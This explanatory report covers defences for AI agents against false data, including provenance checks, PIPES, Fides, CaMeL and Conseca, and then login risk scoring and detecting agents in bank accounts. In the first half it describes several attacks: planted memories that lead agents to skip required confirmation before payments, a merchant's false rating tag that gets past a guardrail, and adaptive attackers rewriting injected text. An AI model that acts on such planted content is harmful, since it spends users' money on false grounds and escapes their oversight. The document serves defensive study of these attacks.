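A false record can also stop an agent from asking the user for confirmation, because the model decides whether to ask based on the same falsified context. One planted memory in CrAIBench was a statement that the user had already approved a vote and that no confirmation was necessary. Patlan and colleagues told the agents to get explicit confirmation before every financial transaction, but the agents often acted on the more manipulative memories anyway.

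A warning from another model may not help the user either. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the output check referred 14 of the 108 forged-data attacks to a person, but it identified the forged data as the problem in only one and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13. A reviewer who looked into those reasons and found nothing wrong might well let the attack through.

Patlan and colleagues suggest confirming risky actions through a separate channel, such as an email or a phone notification. This helps only if the message does not rely on what the agent reports. A notification written by the agent would repeat the same false information, while one written by the payment software would show the address that will actually receive the money. To check the maintainer's comment, the programmer would have to open the project's page and read the discussion there.

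Choi and colleagues note that a developer could detect the attack by rechecking the code change outside the agent, but would then be doing the work the agent was supposed to save. Such checks are practical for a user who makes one large payment a month, but not for one whose agent makes hundreds of trades a day.

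## Provenance: checking who supplied a value

An agent that can identify the author of each comment with certainty will not mistake a stranger's advice for a maintainer's. A system can get closer to that certainty if it receives evidence of origin that the attacker cannot produce, or if it is given rules in advance for which source may supply which value.

### What a signed record proves

The most common evidence of origin is a *digital signature*. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing and checking take four steps:

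1. The signer's software computes a hash of the record.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the record that arrived.
4. The recipient uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

If the signature matches the public key, someone with the private key signed exactly this record. The recipient also needs to know whose key it is. A *certificate*, signed by an organisation the recipient trusts, ties the public key to a name. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything in the owner's name until the issuer revokes the certificate.

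*Device attestation* is signed evidence about a machine. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334* describes three roles: the device produces evidence about its state, a verifier compares that evidence with a policy, and a third party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. Attestation can expose a phone whose owner has replaced the operating system. It may not expose a ghost driver who uses Android's test-location setting, because that setting is part of the genuine system, so the verifier would have to check the setting too.

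A *content credential* is a signed record of a media file's history. It uses the C2PA format, whose timestamps proved unreliable. The coalition behind the format, C2PA (2025), divides a credential into three parts. *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as that a camera created it or that someone edited it. A *claim* ties the assertions to the signer, and a signature protects the whole. One required assertion ties the credential to the file itself, so changing a single pixel makes the credential invalid. Software that reads the credential also checks whether the issuer of the signer's certificate is on a trusted list.

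| Signed record | What a valid check proves | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly this data | The data, and the signer's identity if a thief has the key |
| Device attestation | The device's reported state satisfies the verifier's policy | What its sensors received, and who is using it |
| Content credential | A particular signer vouched for this file, and nobody has changed it since | The scene, the place and the statements in the credential |

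C2PA states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. In one threat it lists, someone photographs a television screen, the camera correctly signs what came through the lens, and viewers mistake the picture for one of a real event. An attacker could also open the camera and feed false image data to its processor before the camera signs it.

A location can be false in the same way. Suppose a camera in Oslo receives false satellite signals that place it in Bergen. The camera writes Bergen into the file and signs it. The valid signature and genuine certificate show that nobody has altered the file since, but only a check on the position itself could reveal the error.

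Signing devices can also have bugs. Nikon Z6 III owner Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture that came mostly from an unsigned image. Nikon suspended its authentication service on 5 September 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later used the flaw to obtain a valid credential for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so Nikon also had to revoke those it had already issued.

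A missing credential is weak evidence of forgery, because most files never had one and anyone can remove one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

### A merchant's tag that claims a platform rating

Signatures help little when one response mixes unsigned material from several parties. For example, when a food-delivery app sends an agent a list of restaurants, the app supplies the ratings and each merchant writes its own tags.

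*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) shows how a merchant can exploit this. A user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. If the owner of Attacker Noodles writes a tag containing a command to ignore other restaurants, a *guardrail* (a second model that reviews the agent's actions) detects the command and blocks the order. If the tag instead lists the restaurant's platform rating as 4.9, the agent orders from Attacker Noodles and the guardrail approves the order.

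The NVIDIA researchers call this *provenance overreach*. A merchant's tag is not a valid source for a platform rating, even if the number is correct, so a defence can reject the tag without finding out the true rating.

PIPES, their defence, screens each tool response before the agent reads it:

1. Ordinary software divides the response into units, such as single fields, emails or product reviews.
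2. The software gives a language model what it knows about each unit's source and the kind of content the unit should contain.
3. The model applies two tests to every unit. Does the content fit what this unit should contain? Does it contradict or try to override a more trusted source?
4. The system removes any unit that fails either test. An operator could choose to show a warning, block the whole response or ask a person instead.

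The false tag fails both tests because it doesn't describe the restaurant or its food, and its figure of 4.9 contradicts the platform's own figure of 3.9. A "rice noodles" tag passes, because an untrusted source alone is not a reason to reject a value.

For structured data such as the restaurant list, PIPES relies on a contract, written in advance, that specifies who controls each field and what belongs in it. The language model assesses only free text. Ordinary code checks the format of numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices, and PIPES then treats these values as trusted facts and checks the text against them. The researchers expect tool developers to publish these contracts. For the experiments, they wrote the missing ones using the tools' documentation and up to ten ordinary values per field.

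A fixed contract is less useful for emails and web pages, which can be about almost anything, so PIPES also uses the agent's previous steps. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, PIPES expects a code from GitHub. An email from someone else that supplies a code fails both tests. The mail application provides the sender's address separately, so an attacker cannot change it by forging a sender inside the message.

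### Results against attackers who adapted

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on two benchmarks. The 135 attacks from VitaBench targeted agents that order deliveries, use local services or book travel. The 60 attacks from AgentDyn targeted agents that shop, work with GitHub or handle everyday tasks. In each attack, the attacker controlled one part of one tool response and tried to cause a particular action, such as an order with the wrong quantity, date or address.

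The attacker was a language model with up to ten attempts per attack. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning, the defence's verdict and the contract, if there was one, and then rewrote the text. A real merchant would rarely have all this information.

The table gives averages over the six groups of tasks, in per cent. The comparison included two rival defences, PromptArmor and DRIFT. PromptArmor looks for planted commands in tool responses and removes them. DRIFT does the same and also checks each action against a plan.

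| Defence | Successful attacks, Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary work completed, Gemma 4 31B | Successful attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary work completed, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 90.6 | 21.6 | 84.0 |
| Action guardrail | 21.0 | 82.5 | 14.8 | 76.2 |
| PromptArmor | 33.7 | 91.2 | 10.7 | 83.6 |
| DRIFT | 11.4 | 83.1 | 7.1 | 79.5 |
| PIPES | 2.3 | 92.5 | 1.1 | 86.5 |

With PIPES, 4 of the 195 attacks succeeded against the Gemma agent and 3 against Luna. The small gains in completed work are probably due to chance, since each AgentDyn group has only 20 tasks, so one task moves its score by 5 points. The largest loss in any group was 5 points, or one task.

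On structured data, PIPES flagged attacks almost entirely because the text did not belong in its field. Attacks in emails and web pages more often failed both this test and the comparison with a more trusted source. Units rarely failed only the comparison.

Gemma 4 31B also played the attacker and ran the PIPES tests. A stronger attacking model might find wording that gets past them, so the low success rates may not hold against every adaptive attacker. PIPES adds a model call for each response it screens, which takes time and money.

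### Why a check on the action misses false facts

The guardrail reads the user's request, the recent history and the action the agent proposes. In the noodle example, the history already contains the false 4.9, so an order from Attacker Noodles follows from the request.

The measurements fit this explanation. On VitaBench, the guardrail cut the success rate of attacks on Luna only from 36 to 28 per cent. The researchers had chosen attacks that made small changes to a task the user wanted. On AgentDyn, no more than 5 per cent of attacks got past the guardrail in any group. AgentDyn's attack goals come from a benchmark built to test planted instructions, and they probably differ more visibly from the user's request.

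The guardrail also blocked legitimate actions. In AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub groups, the Gemma agent completed 95 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence and 70 per cent with the guardrail.

### Tracking trust through a computation

Instead of judging what a value contains, a system can record where it came from and limit what it may influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called Fides. Each piece of data carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were:

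T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. If Anna and Ben can edit one file, and Ben and Carla can edit another, then all three could have influenced a summary of both files.

Once a model has read an untrusted email, Fides treats everything the model produces from that context as untrusted, including its decision to call a tool. A policy can require that any action with real consequences, such as a payment, come from a trusted decision. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

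Applied this simply, the rule would stop an agent from sending anything after it had opened its first email from an outsider. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the *planner*, the model that chooses the actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and Fides stores the emails under a variable name. The planner receives only the name.
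2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. Fides stores this under a second name.
3. The planner tells the message tool to send whatever is stored under the second name to the colleague.

The planner chose the action and the recipient without reading the emails, so both count as trusted. If the plan depends on something in the emails, such as whether one contains a meeting request, the separate model can return a yes or no. A policy may accept that answer because a single bit cannot hold a planted command.

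CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses the same division, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. Its planner writes the steps as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the untrusted data and decides which tool calls to allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL needs no access to the language model's internals, so a company can add it around a model it doesn't control.

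Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. When Fides enforced its policies, none did, but the agent completed an average of 50 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 84 per cent. An agent that followed the same policies without hiding any text completed 42 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the hidden variables better.

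The policy is meant to stop some of the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and do what it describes. If an outsider could have written the file, Fides cannot allow a payment based on it, even when the file is legitimate.

The zero also excludes attacks that change only the text the agent passes on. An email could cause the separate model to write an empty summary, and the planner would send it to the right person. A stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of outsiders' emails.

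In the noodle example, Fides could show the planner the platform's ratings and hide the merchant's tags, so the false 4.9 would have no effect. But the user also wants mild noodles, and perhaps only the merchant describes how spicy they are. If the separate model reads a false description and answers "yes, mild", that one bit is enough to make the planner choose the wrong dish. Limiting the size of an answer blocks planted commands much better than it blocks false facts.

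### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

The same action can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Deleting files is expected when clearing out a folder but not when summarising email. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, therefore propose writing a new policy for each request. In their system, Conseca, developed at Google, a language model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. This model receives only the user's request, the tools' documentation and facts the developer has marked as trusted.

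In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The trusted facts include her username and the list of email addresses. The resulting policy allows only messages from Alice to addresses at her workplace with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason that a person can check. Later emails cannot alter the rules, because the model that writes the rules never reads those emails.

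Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 computer tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Over five runs, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and zero with a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

The researchers then planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails. The test used only one planted email, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure a success rate.

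The developer also has to decide which facts to trust. A list of colleagues' addresses lets the model write a stricter rule. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so an attacker could use the list to inject one. Tasks such as "do what my manager's email asks" are harder still, because the model has to write the policy without knowing what the email asks.

Conseca would probably not stop the false restaurant rating. If it generated the policy before the agent searched, the policy could limit the order to one portion of noodles but could not yet specify the right restaurant. It would block an order for 50 portions but allow one portion from Attacker Noodles.

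### Comparing several documents

Some false claims come from the source expected to make them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90 per cent after three days. The seller is the natural source for its own refund terms, and the promise contains no command. An agent has to check other sources to find out whether the promise is true.

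Schlichtkrull proposes that agents work like professional fact-checkers. The agent first picks out the claims that matter most, because every search takes time and money. It then searches for evidence and investigates how reliable each source is. Finally, it decides what to believe and explains the decision to the user.

An experiment tested part of this process on 19 models from 2025 or earlier. In each of 60 scenarios, a research agent had found a deceptive document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The documents covered finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products. On average, the models included about 88 per cent of them. They included fake charities more often than any other kind, and almost every model included all of those.

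Schlichtkrull then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The average inclusion rate fell to 39 per cent with the refutation, 15 per cent with the description of the source, and 5 per cent with both. Information about the source thus helped more than a direct contradiction. Larger models were not consistently better at using either.

These figures show how models use good evidence when they are given it, since the agents did not have to search for the refutations and source descriptions. The experiment also could not measure a false positive rate, because all 60 documents were deceptive. A model that rejected every document with a warning attached would have scored perfectly.

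Finding the evidence is harder. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems judged only 60 to 65 per cent of real claims correctly. An attacker can also plant supporting evidence where the agent will search. Fake disaster charities are also hard to catch in time, because people donate most in the days after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate.

### A plausible lie from the expected source

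Suppose the owner of Attacker Noodles leaves the rating alone but tags a very hot dish as "mild". The tag describes the food, as a tag should, and comes from the merchant, the expected source. The platform has no figure that contradicts it, so PIPES lets it through. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their system tests whether a source may make a claim but not whether the claim is true.

The low attack rates hardly measure this kind of lie. When building the 135 VitaBench attacks, the researchers discarded cases where an ordinary value permitted in the field could reasonably have led the agent to the attacker's goal. This makes sense in a test of overreach, but it removes many of the lies that PIPES cannot detect. The attackers also could not change numbers. PIPES treats numbers as trusted facts, so a false preparation time that a merchant supplied in a numeric field would pass unless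 another check caught it.

Each attack also changed only one part of one response. An attacker who controls two sources could make them agree, and PIPES could detect this only if a more trusted source contradicted both.

A signature would not expose the false tag either, because the merchant can sign "mild" even when it is untrue. But it would prove to the platform who made the claim if customers complained. The agent's best evidence before ordering would be reviews from people who had eaten the dish, as long as the merchant had not written the reviews.

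## Behavioural baselines: how they are built and scored

A service can check whether the person typing a correct password owns the account by comparing the login with the account's behavioural baseline. Neither a signature nor a source label can show this.

### What a baseline records

A login baseline can be quite small. At Telenor, Wiefling and colleagues had four items for each login: the IP address, the time, the signal delay, and the text that identifies the browser, operating system and device. The service replaced each address with a hash, which is enough because scoring only requires checking whether an address has appeared before. Most of the analysis used just the address and the browser text, which had done well when *What's in Score for Website Users* tested 247 features on a website for medical students.

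An employer can record more, because it also sees what people do after they log in. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. For each user, it counts the applications, IP addresses, devices and types of request over the last 14 days, and calculates the share of logins that succeeded. It can add the user's usual hours and the actions that normally follow a login. It also keeps baselines for devices and job roles, so it can compare an accountant with other accountants.

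Two weeks of history may be enough for employees who log in every day, but almost half of Telenor's users logged in less than once a month. Wiefling and colleagues tested what happens if a service deletes older logins. Three months of history was enough against attackers who did not try to match the victim's country, but the service needed at least six months against attackers who imitated the victim's location and browser. With less history, a system set to stop 99 per cent of these attackers challenged even daily users at almost every login.

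A baseline can also come to treat an intruder's logins as normal if they enter the history. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore leave flagged events out of the baseline until an expert has cleared them, but this doesn't help against an intruder the system never flagged.

### The Freeman score

*Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) contains the first public evaluation of a login-scoring system, using LinkedIn data. Wiefling and colleagues report that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used a similar method and probably still do.

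The score weighs two explanations for a login with the correct password: either an attacker has it, or the user is logging in as usual. In the basic version, which Wiefling and colleagues used, the score for user u is

S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁|u)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂|u)] × … × [p(u|attack) / p(u|legitimate)]

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the login's feature values, such as its network and browser. The term p(x₁) is the share of all users' logins that have the value x₁, and p(x₁|u) is the share of this user's own logins that have it. The numerators represent the attacker, on the assumption that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim will use the same mix of networks and browsers as the service's users in general.

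Take a user who nearly always logs in from home, and set the last factor to 1. The shares are invented.

| Login | Feature | Share of all logins | Share of this user's logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Home network | 2% | 90% | 0.022 |
| Familiar | Usual browser | 10% | 95% | 0.105 |
| Unfamiliar | Foreign network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | Different browser | 10% | 1% | 10 |

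The familiar login scores (0.02/0.90) × (0.10/0.95), or about 0.0023. The unfamiliar one scores (0.005/0.001) × (0.10/0.01) = 50, about 21,000 times as high. Freeman and colleagues suggest two thresholds. The service admits logins that score below the lower threshold, refuses those above the higher one, and asks for a step-up check for those in between.

A match on a rare value lowers the score more than a match on a common one. If half of all logins used the user's usual browser, the browser's ratio would be 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 instead of 0.105, since an attacker could easily have the same browser by chance.

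The last factor divides the user's chance of being the target of an attack by the user's share of all legitimate logins. A service without attack data can assume that all users are equally likely targets. With 1,000 users and 10,000 logins, someone who has logged in ten times gets a factor of (1/1,000) / (10/10,000) = 1. Someone with 100 logins gets 0.1, and someone with a single login gets 10. If their network and browser ratios are the same, the person with one login therefore gets a score 100 times higher than the person with 100.

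### Values the user has never had before

If a user has never logged in from a certain network, p(x|u) is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Smoothing* avoids this by reserving some probability for values that haven't appeared yet. Freeman and colleagues give the example of nine logins from nine different addresses. Each address gets a probability of 1/9, which leaves nothing for any other address. If the service assumes three more addresses exist, every address, old or new, gets 1/12.

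This simple version treats a new address from the user's regular internet provider like one from a country the user has never visited, so Freeman and colleagues smooth within groups. Suppose three of the nine logins came through one provider. If the service assumes that provider has one more address it hasn't seen, a new address from there gets 3/9 × 1/4 = 1/12, while an address from a new country gets only 1/18.

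They considered even this gap far too small, so they assumed that each group had as many unseen addresses as seen ones, instead of just one. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, this change raised the share of attacks detected from 43 to 88 per cent. Both versions used the same features, so the improvement came entirely from how the score handled unseen values.

### Features that occur together

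Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a user makes one login in twenty from a phone, always with the same mobile network and browser. Among all users, the network accounts for 10 per cent of logins and the browser for 40 per cent, and everyone on that network uses that browser. The formula gives (0.10/0.05) × (0.40/0.05) = 16. But the network determines the browser here, so the browser adds no information and the correct ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2. The score is eight times too high because it counts the switch to a phone twice.

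Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that IP address and browser text are related in this way, but found that each still improved detection. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the address alone caught 44 per cent of attacks, the browser text alone 47 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Weighting each term of the formula by how well it had separated known takeovers from legitimate logins raised this to 89 per cent.

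The 89 per cent combines two kinds of attack on LinkedIn. The weighted score caught 95 per cent of the logins in an attack by a botnet (a network of infected computers) and 77 per cent of the accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. A rule that flags any login from a new country would have caught 99 per cent of the botnet's logins but only about 7 per cent of the compromised accounts. That comparison is biased against the rule, because LinkedIn's defences already checked the country and the compromised accounts had got past them.

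### A year of logins at Telenor

Freeman and colleagues tested about 300,000 legitimate logins. Wiefling and colleagues applied the basic score to a service with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. They replayed the legitimate logins in order and calculated each score only from the history available at that moment. They then tested four types of attacker, all of whom had the correct password:

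- The *naive* attacker logs in from anywhere in the world. The researchers took these addresses from failed logins that matched a list of known attack addresses.
- The *VPN* attacker knows the victim's country and uses a popular browser. These logins came from known attack addresses in Norway.
- The *targeted* attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser. The researchers approximated this with the addresses and browsers that appeared most often in failed logins, so these attackers did not copy individual victims.
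- The *very targeted* attackers are the real intruders behind the 87 takeovers that Telenor had detected.

For the first three types, the table shows how often the system asked the median user with twelve logins on record for more proof.

| Share of attacks stopped | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Every 2 logins | Every 1.7 logins | Every 1.5 logins |
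| 99.5% | Every 4 | Every 3 | Every 2.4 |
| 99% | Every 6 | Every 4 | Every 4 |
| 98% | Every 12 | Every 6 | Every 6 |
| 90% | Never | Every 12 | Every 12 |

The real takeovers were much harder to detect. Raising the share caught from 78 to 83 per cent, or about four more takeovers, required challenging this user once every 1.7 logins instead of once every six.

Few Telenor users had twelve logins on record. The average user logged in 3.8 times during the year, and the median user twice. With four logins on record, the median user faced a check at every fourth login if the system stopped 90 to 98 per cent of targeted attackers, and at every second login if it stopped 99 per cent or more.

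Detecting most of the attacks didn't require such a sensitive system, because 97 per cent of those the researchers identified came from abroad. Only about 58,000 came from the victim's own country. Attackers who used ordinary home connections may be missing from this count, so the true share of domestic attacks could be higher.

The researchers also tried a simpler score, which counts how many features exactly match an earlier login. It can take only a few values, so an operator cannot adjust the threshold finely. Moving it by the smallest possible step cut the share of attackers stopped from 96 to 53 per cent, whereas with the Freeman score the share changed gradually.

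Adding information about past attacks improved detection at LinkedIn but had the opposite effect at the other company. LinkedIn's version multiplies each ratio by the probability that the feature value belongs to an attack, taken from the company's abuse records. Without this factor, the share of compromised accounts detected fell from 77 to 60 per cent, and the share of simulated attackers detected fell from 74 to 19 per cent when they had the victim's browser and an IP address in the victim's country.

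When Telenor calculated a similar factor from failed logins, the system had to challenge legitimate users more often to stop the same share of attackers. Attackers had probably chosen popular browsers, so everyone using them received a higher score. Failed logins are a much cruder source than LinkedIn's abuse records, which may explain the difference.

### New and infrequent users

A new account has no history to compare with. Freeman and colleagues excluded new accounts from their test because they had not designed the score to protect them. At Telenor, a system that stopped 99.5 per cent of targeted attackers challenged the median user at half or more of their logins until it had eight on record. For people who logged in daily, the rate fell below half once it had four.

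People who log in rarely may never reach that point, and their circumstances change more between visits, for example when the browser updates or the internet provider assigns a new address. When the system stopped 99 per cent of VPN and targeted attackers, the average daily user faced a check at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. The formula's last factor also gives these infrequent users a higher score even when their network and browser haven't changed.

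One check a month may be tolerable, but Wiefling and colleagues warn that someone who meets an unexpected check after several months may be unable to pass it. To give people who log in less than once a month the same experience as daily users, an operator would have to lower the share of targeted attackers it stops from 99.5 to 97 per cent.

Part of the burden on new users comes from using a single threshold for everyone. Legitimate users' scores fall as their history grows, so a threshold that suits an established user is too strict for a new one. The researchers trained a model to set the threshold from each user's number of recorded logins. The median user was then never checked at more than half of all logins, and the system still stopped about 99.5 per cent of targeted attackers.

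Ghantasala and colleagues propose lending new employees the baseline of their job role. If n is the number of events on record for the user and κ is a constant that the operator chooses, the baseline is

b = [n / (n + κ)] × b(user) + [κ / (n + κ)] × b(role)

Suppose κ is 10, and a new accountant with five logins has used two applications, while accountants typically use eight. The estimate is then 5/15 × 2 + 10/15 × 8 = 6 applications. As the number of logins n grows, the accountant's own habits replace those of the role. The system also ignores whether a device or address is new until the user has some history, because otherwise everything an employee did on the first day would look suspicious. However, a thief who takes over the account during that first period benefits from the same leniency.

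Borrowed baselines work only if the people in a group behave alike. Wiefling and colleagues point out that in rural Myanmar, phone shop staff often set up online accounts for their customers. A service that expects one household per connection may classify these sign-ups as mass registration by a fraudster.

### A general anomaly detector on real attacks

The Freeman score includes an assumption about how attackers behave. A general anomaly detector has no such assumption and only measures how unusual an event is. Ghantasala and colleagues use a common type, the *isolation forest*:

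1. The software takes a random sample of past events.
2. It picks a random feature, such as the number of failed logins, and splits the sample at a random value.
3. It keeps splitting each part until every event is on its own, or until it reaches a set limit.
4. It repeats this with many samples and averages the number of splits, h, needed to isolate an event.

An event with extreme values needs few splits to isolate. Each event's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the number of splits it needs and c is the average number expected for a sample of that size. An event that needs the expected number scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores 0.71.

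The researchers tested this detector on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a *red team*, a group hired to attack the network, had used real accounts. They kept every account the red team had used and a tenth of the others, 1,231 users in all. For each user and day, they measured the amount of activity, how much of it was new or rare for that user, and how it compared with the activity of similar users. Over 16 days, the test covered 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day), 60 of which included an attack.

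The researchers compared the framework with two simpler methods. One ranks users by how many computers they logged in to for the first time in two weeks. The other is an isolation forest given only basic counts, such as logins and failures. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen attack day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary day, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

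| Method | Ranking score | Attack days found with ten alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new computers | 0.761 | 3 of 60 |
| Isolation forest, basic counts only | 0.764 | 11 of 60 |
| Full framework | 0.734 | 7 of 60 |

The framework ranked attacks slightly worse than either simple method, and 153 of its 160 alerts were false. With only 60 attack days, a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance. The framework scored 0.775 with a baseline of seven days, 0.696 with one of 21 days, and 0.769 without the comparison between users. The experiment gives no reason to believe that the extra features helped, though it doesn't establish that simple methods are better. Ghantasala and colleagues draw the same conclusion and don't claim that their framework works better than existing methods.

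The researchers mention two handicaps. The Los Alamos data contain no job roles, so they had to group users by similar activity. They also scored whole days, in which a few malicious logins can go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary ones.

A second experiment, with artificial attacks, suggests that the detector is generally worse at spotting quiet attacks than noisy ones. Its ranking score was between 0.97 and 0.99 for noisy attacks, such as a burst of failed logins, which a thief with a working password can avoid. The score was only 0.70 for a few successful logins from an unfamiliar computer, and 0.64 for occasional night-time logins to new computers.

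Honest people also often do unusual things, such as changing jobs, buying laptops or working late before a deadline. A detector that measures only how unusual an event is will flag these users along with the intruders. Adding features can make this worse, because each one is another way for an honest user to stand out.

Wiefling and colleagues considered isolation forests and similar detectors for Telenor but rejected them. These methods work best with numbers, whereas browsers and networks are recorded as names, with no natural distance between Firefox and Safari. The average user also had only about four logins on record, so almost any change looked anomalous. One user's history doesn't show when a new browser version has just reached everyone, so a detector trained only on that history can't account for it, while the Freeman score does so through p(x). An isolation forest also took 2.5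 seconds to retrain and classify a login, which is too slow for a large service.

The Freeman score reached a ranking score of 0.96 at LinkedIn, but this isn't directly comparable with the 0.73 at Los Alamos. LinkedIn's attackers were outsiders using stolen passwords, and they were often identifiable by their networks and browsers. The Los Alamos data contain no browser information.

### Accounts run by AI agents

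Some unusual logins now come from software that the account's owner has chosen to use. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) described AI agents operating inside customer accounts at major US banks. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Her anonymous sources said that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed the agent's actions, and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

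Mills gives no figures on where or when these agents log in. Their effect on a baseline depends on where they run. An agent that operates the owner's browser at home has the usual address and device, so the Freeman score stays low. An agent that runs on a company's servers has a data-centre address and an unfamiliar browser, and it may work at three in the morning. With the invented shares used earlier for a foreign network and a different browser, its first login scores 50, and the bank challenges a session the owner wanted.

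If the owner passes the check and keeps using the agent, the baseline adapts. Once half of the account's logins come from the agent, the agent's score falls to (0.005/0.5) × (0.10/0.5) = 0.002, slightly lower than the owner's score before using the agent. But other customers of the same agent service share its network and browser, so a thief who has the password and subscribes to that service would also score 0.002.

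A bank could avoid mixing the two by keeping separate baselines for the owner and the agent, but it would first have to tell them apart. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested whether a website can distinguish people from agents by their behaviour. They recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people, six simple automated programs and three AI agents. Four classifiers, using 40 features of the web traffic and interactions, assigned visits to the right group 95.8 per cent of the time on average, on tasks that weren't in the training data. The study included few people and agents, and its classifiers don't identify whose agent is visiting.

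*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) collected 1,025 recordings of Claude operating a Chrome browser, including on a login page. Each recording contains the timing of mouse movements, clicks, key presses and scrolling. These timings could reveal an agent running on the owner's own computer, where the network and device look normal.

An agent can also identify itself with a digital signature. The internet company Cloudflare already recognises agents that sign their requests with a registered key. Xu and Li point out that the signature authenticates a claimed identity but doesn't prove that a language model is taking part, since a simple script could use the same identity. The signature also doesn't prove that the account's owner approved the session.

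Once a bank has identified an agent, it can learn little from when and where the agent logs in, because software can run anywhere at any time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends watching for changes in the order in which an agent calls its tools, how much it does, where it sends data and what values it passes to each tool. An agent that had only ever read the balance would stand out if it tried to add a new payee, even if its login looked normal.

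The same work argues that a risk score must not replace fixed rules. A rule can forbid an action, while the score determines whether a permitted action needs extra approval. Mills reports that most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. If a bank enforces that limit, a thief who takes over the agent's access can read the account but cannot move money, however normal the login looks.

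For riskier actions, a bank could ask for proof that a person is present. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a hypothetical administrator who looks up basic facts about a system and then starts many operations in quick succession, which suggests an agent is helping. The security system stops the work until the administrator touches a physical security key. An emailed code would be weaker evidence, because an agent with access to the owner's mailbox could read it. But requiring a touch would also stop a legitimate agent working while its owner sleeps.

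## Deciding when location and behaviour disagree

A bank that checks both location and behaviour gets two results for every login, and they often conflict. A customer may appear to log in from Singapore on their usual laptop, or from home in Oslo on a device the account has never used. Here "behaviour" means everything in the baseline except location: the device, the hours, and what the user does after logging in.

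| Location | Behaviour | Innocent explanations | Hostile explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Usual | Travel, a VPN, an error in the geolocation database | A thief abroad who copied the owner's browser or stole an open session |
| Usual | Odd | A relative, a new laptop, an AI agent working for the owner | A thief using a nearby proxy or a remotely operated machine |
| Odd | Odd | The owner bought a new phone abroad | Account takeover |
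| Usual | Usual | The owner is logging in as always | A good imitator, or a thief with access to the owner's device |

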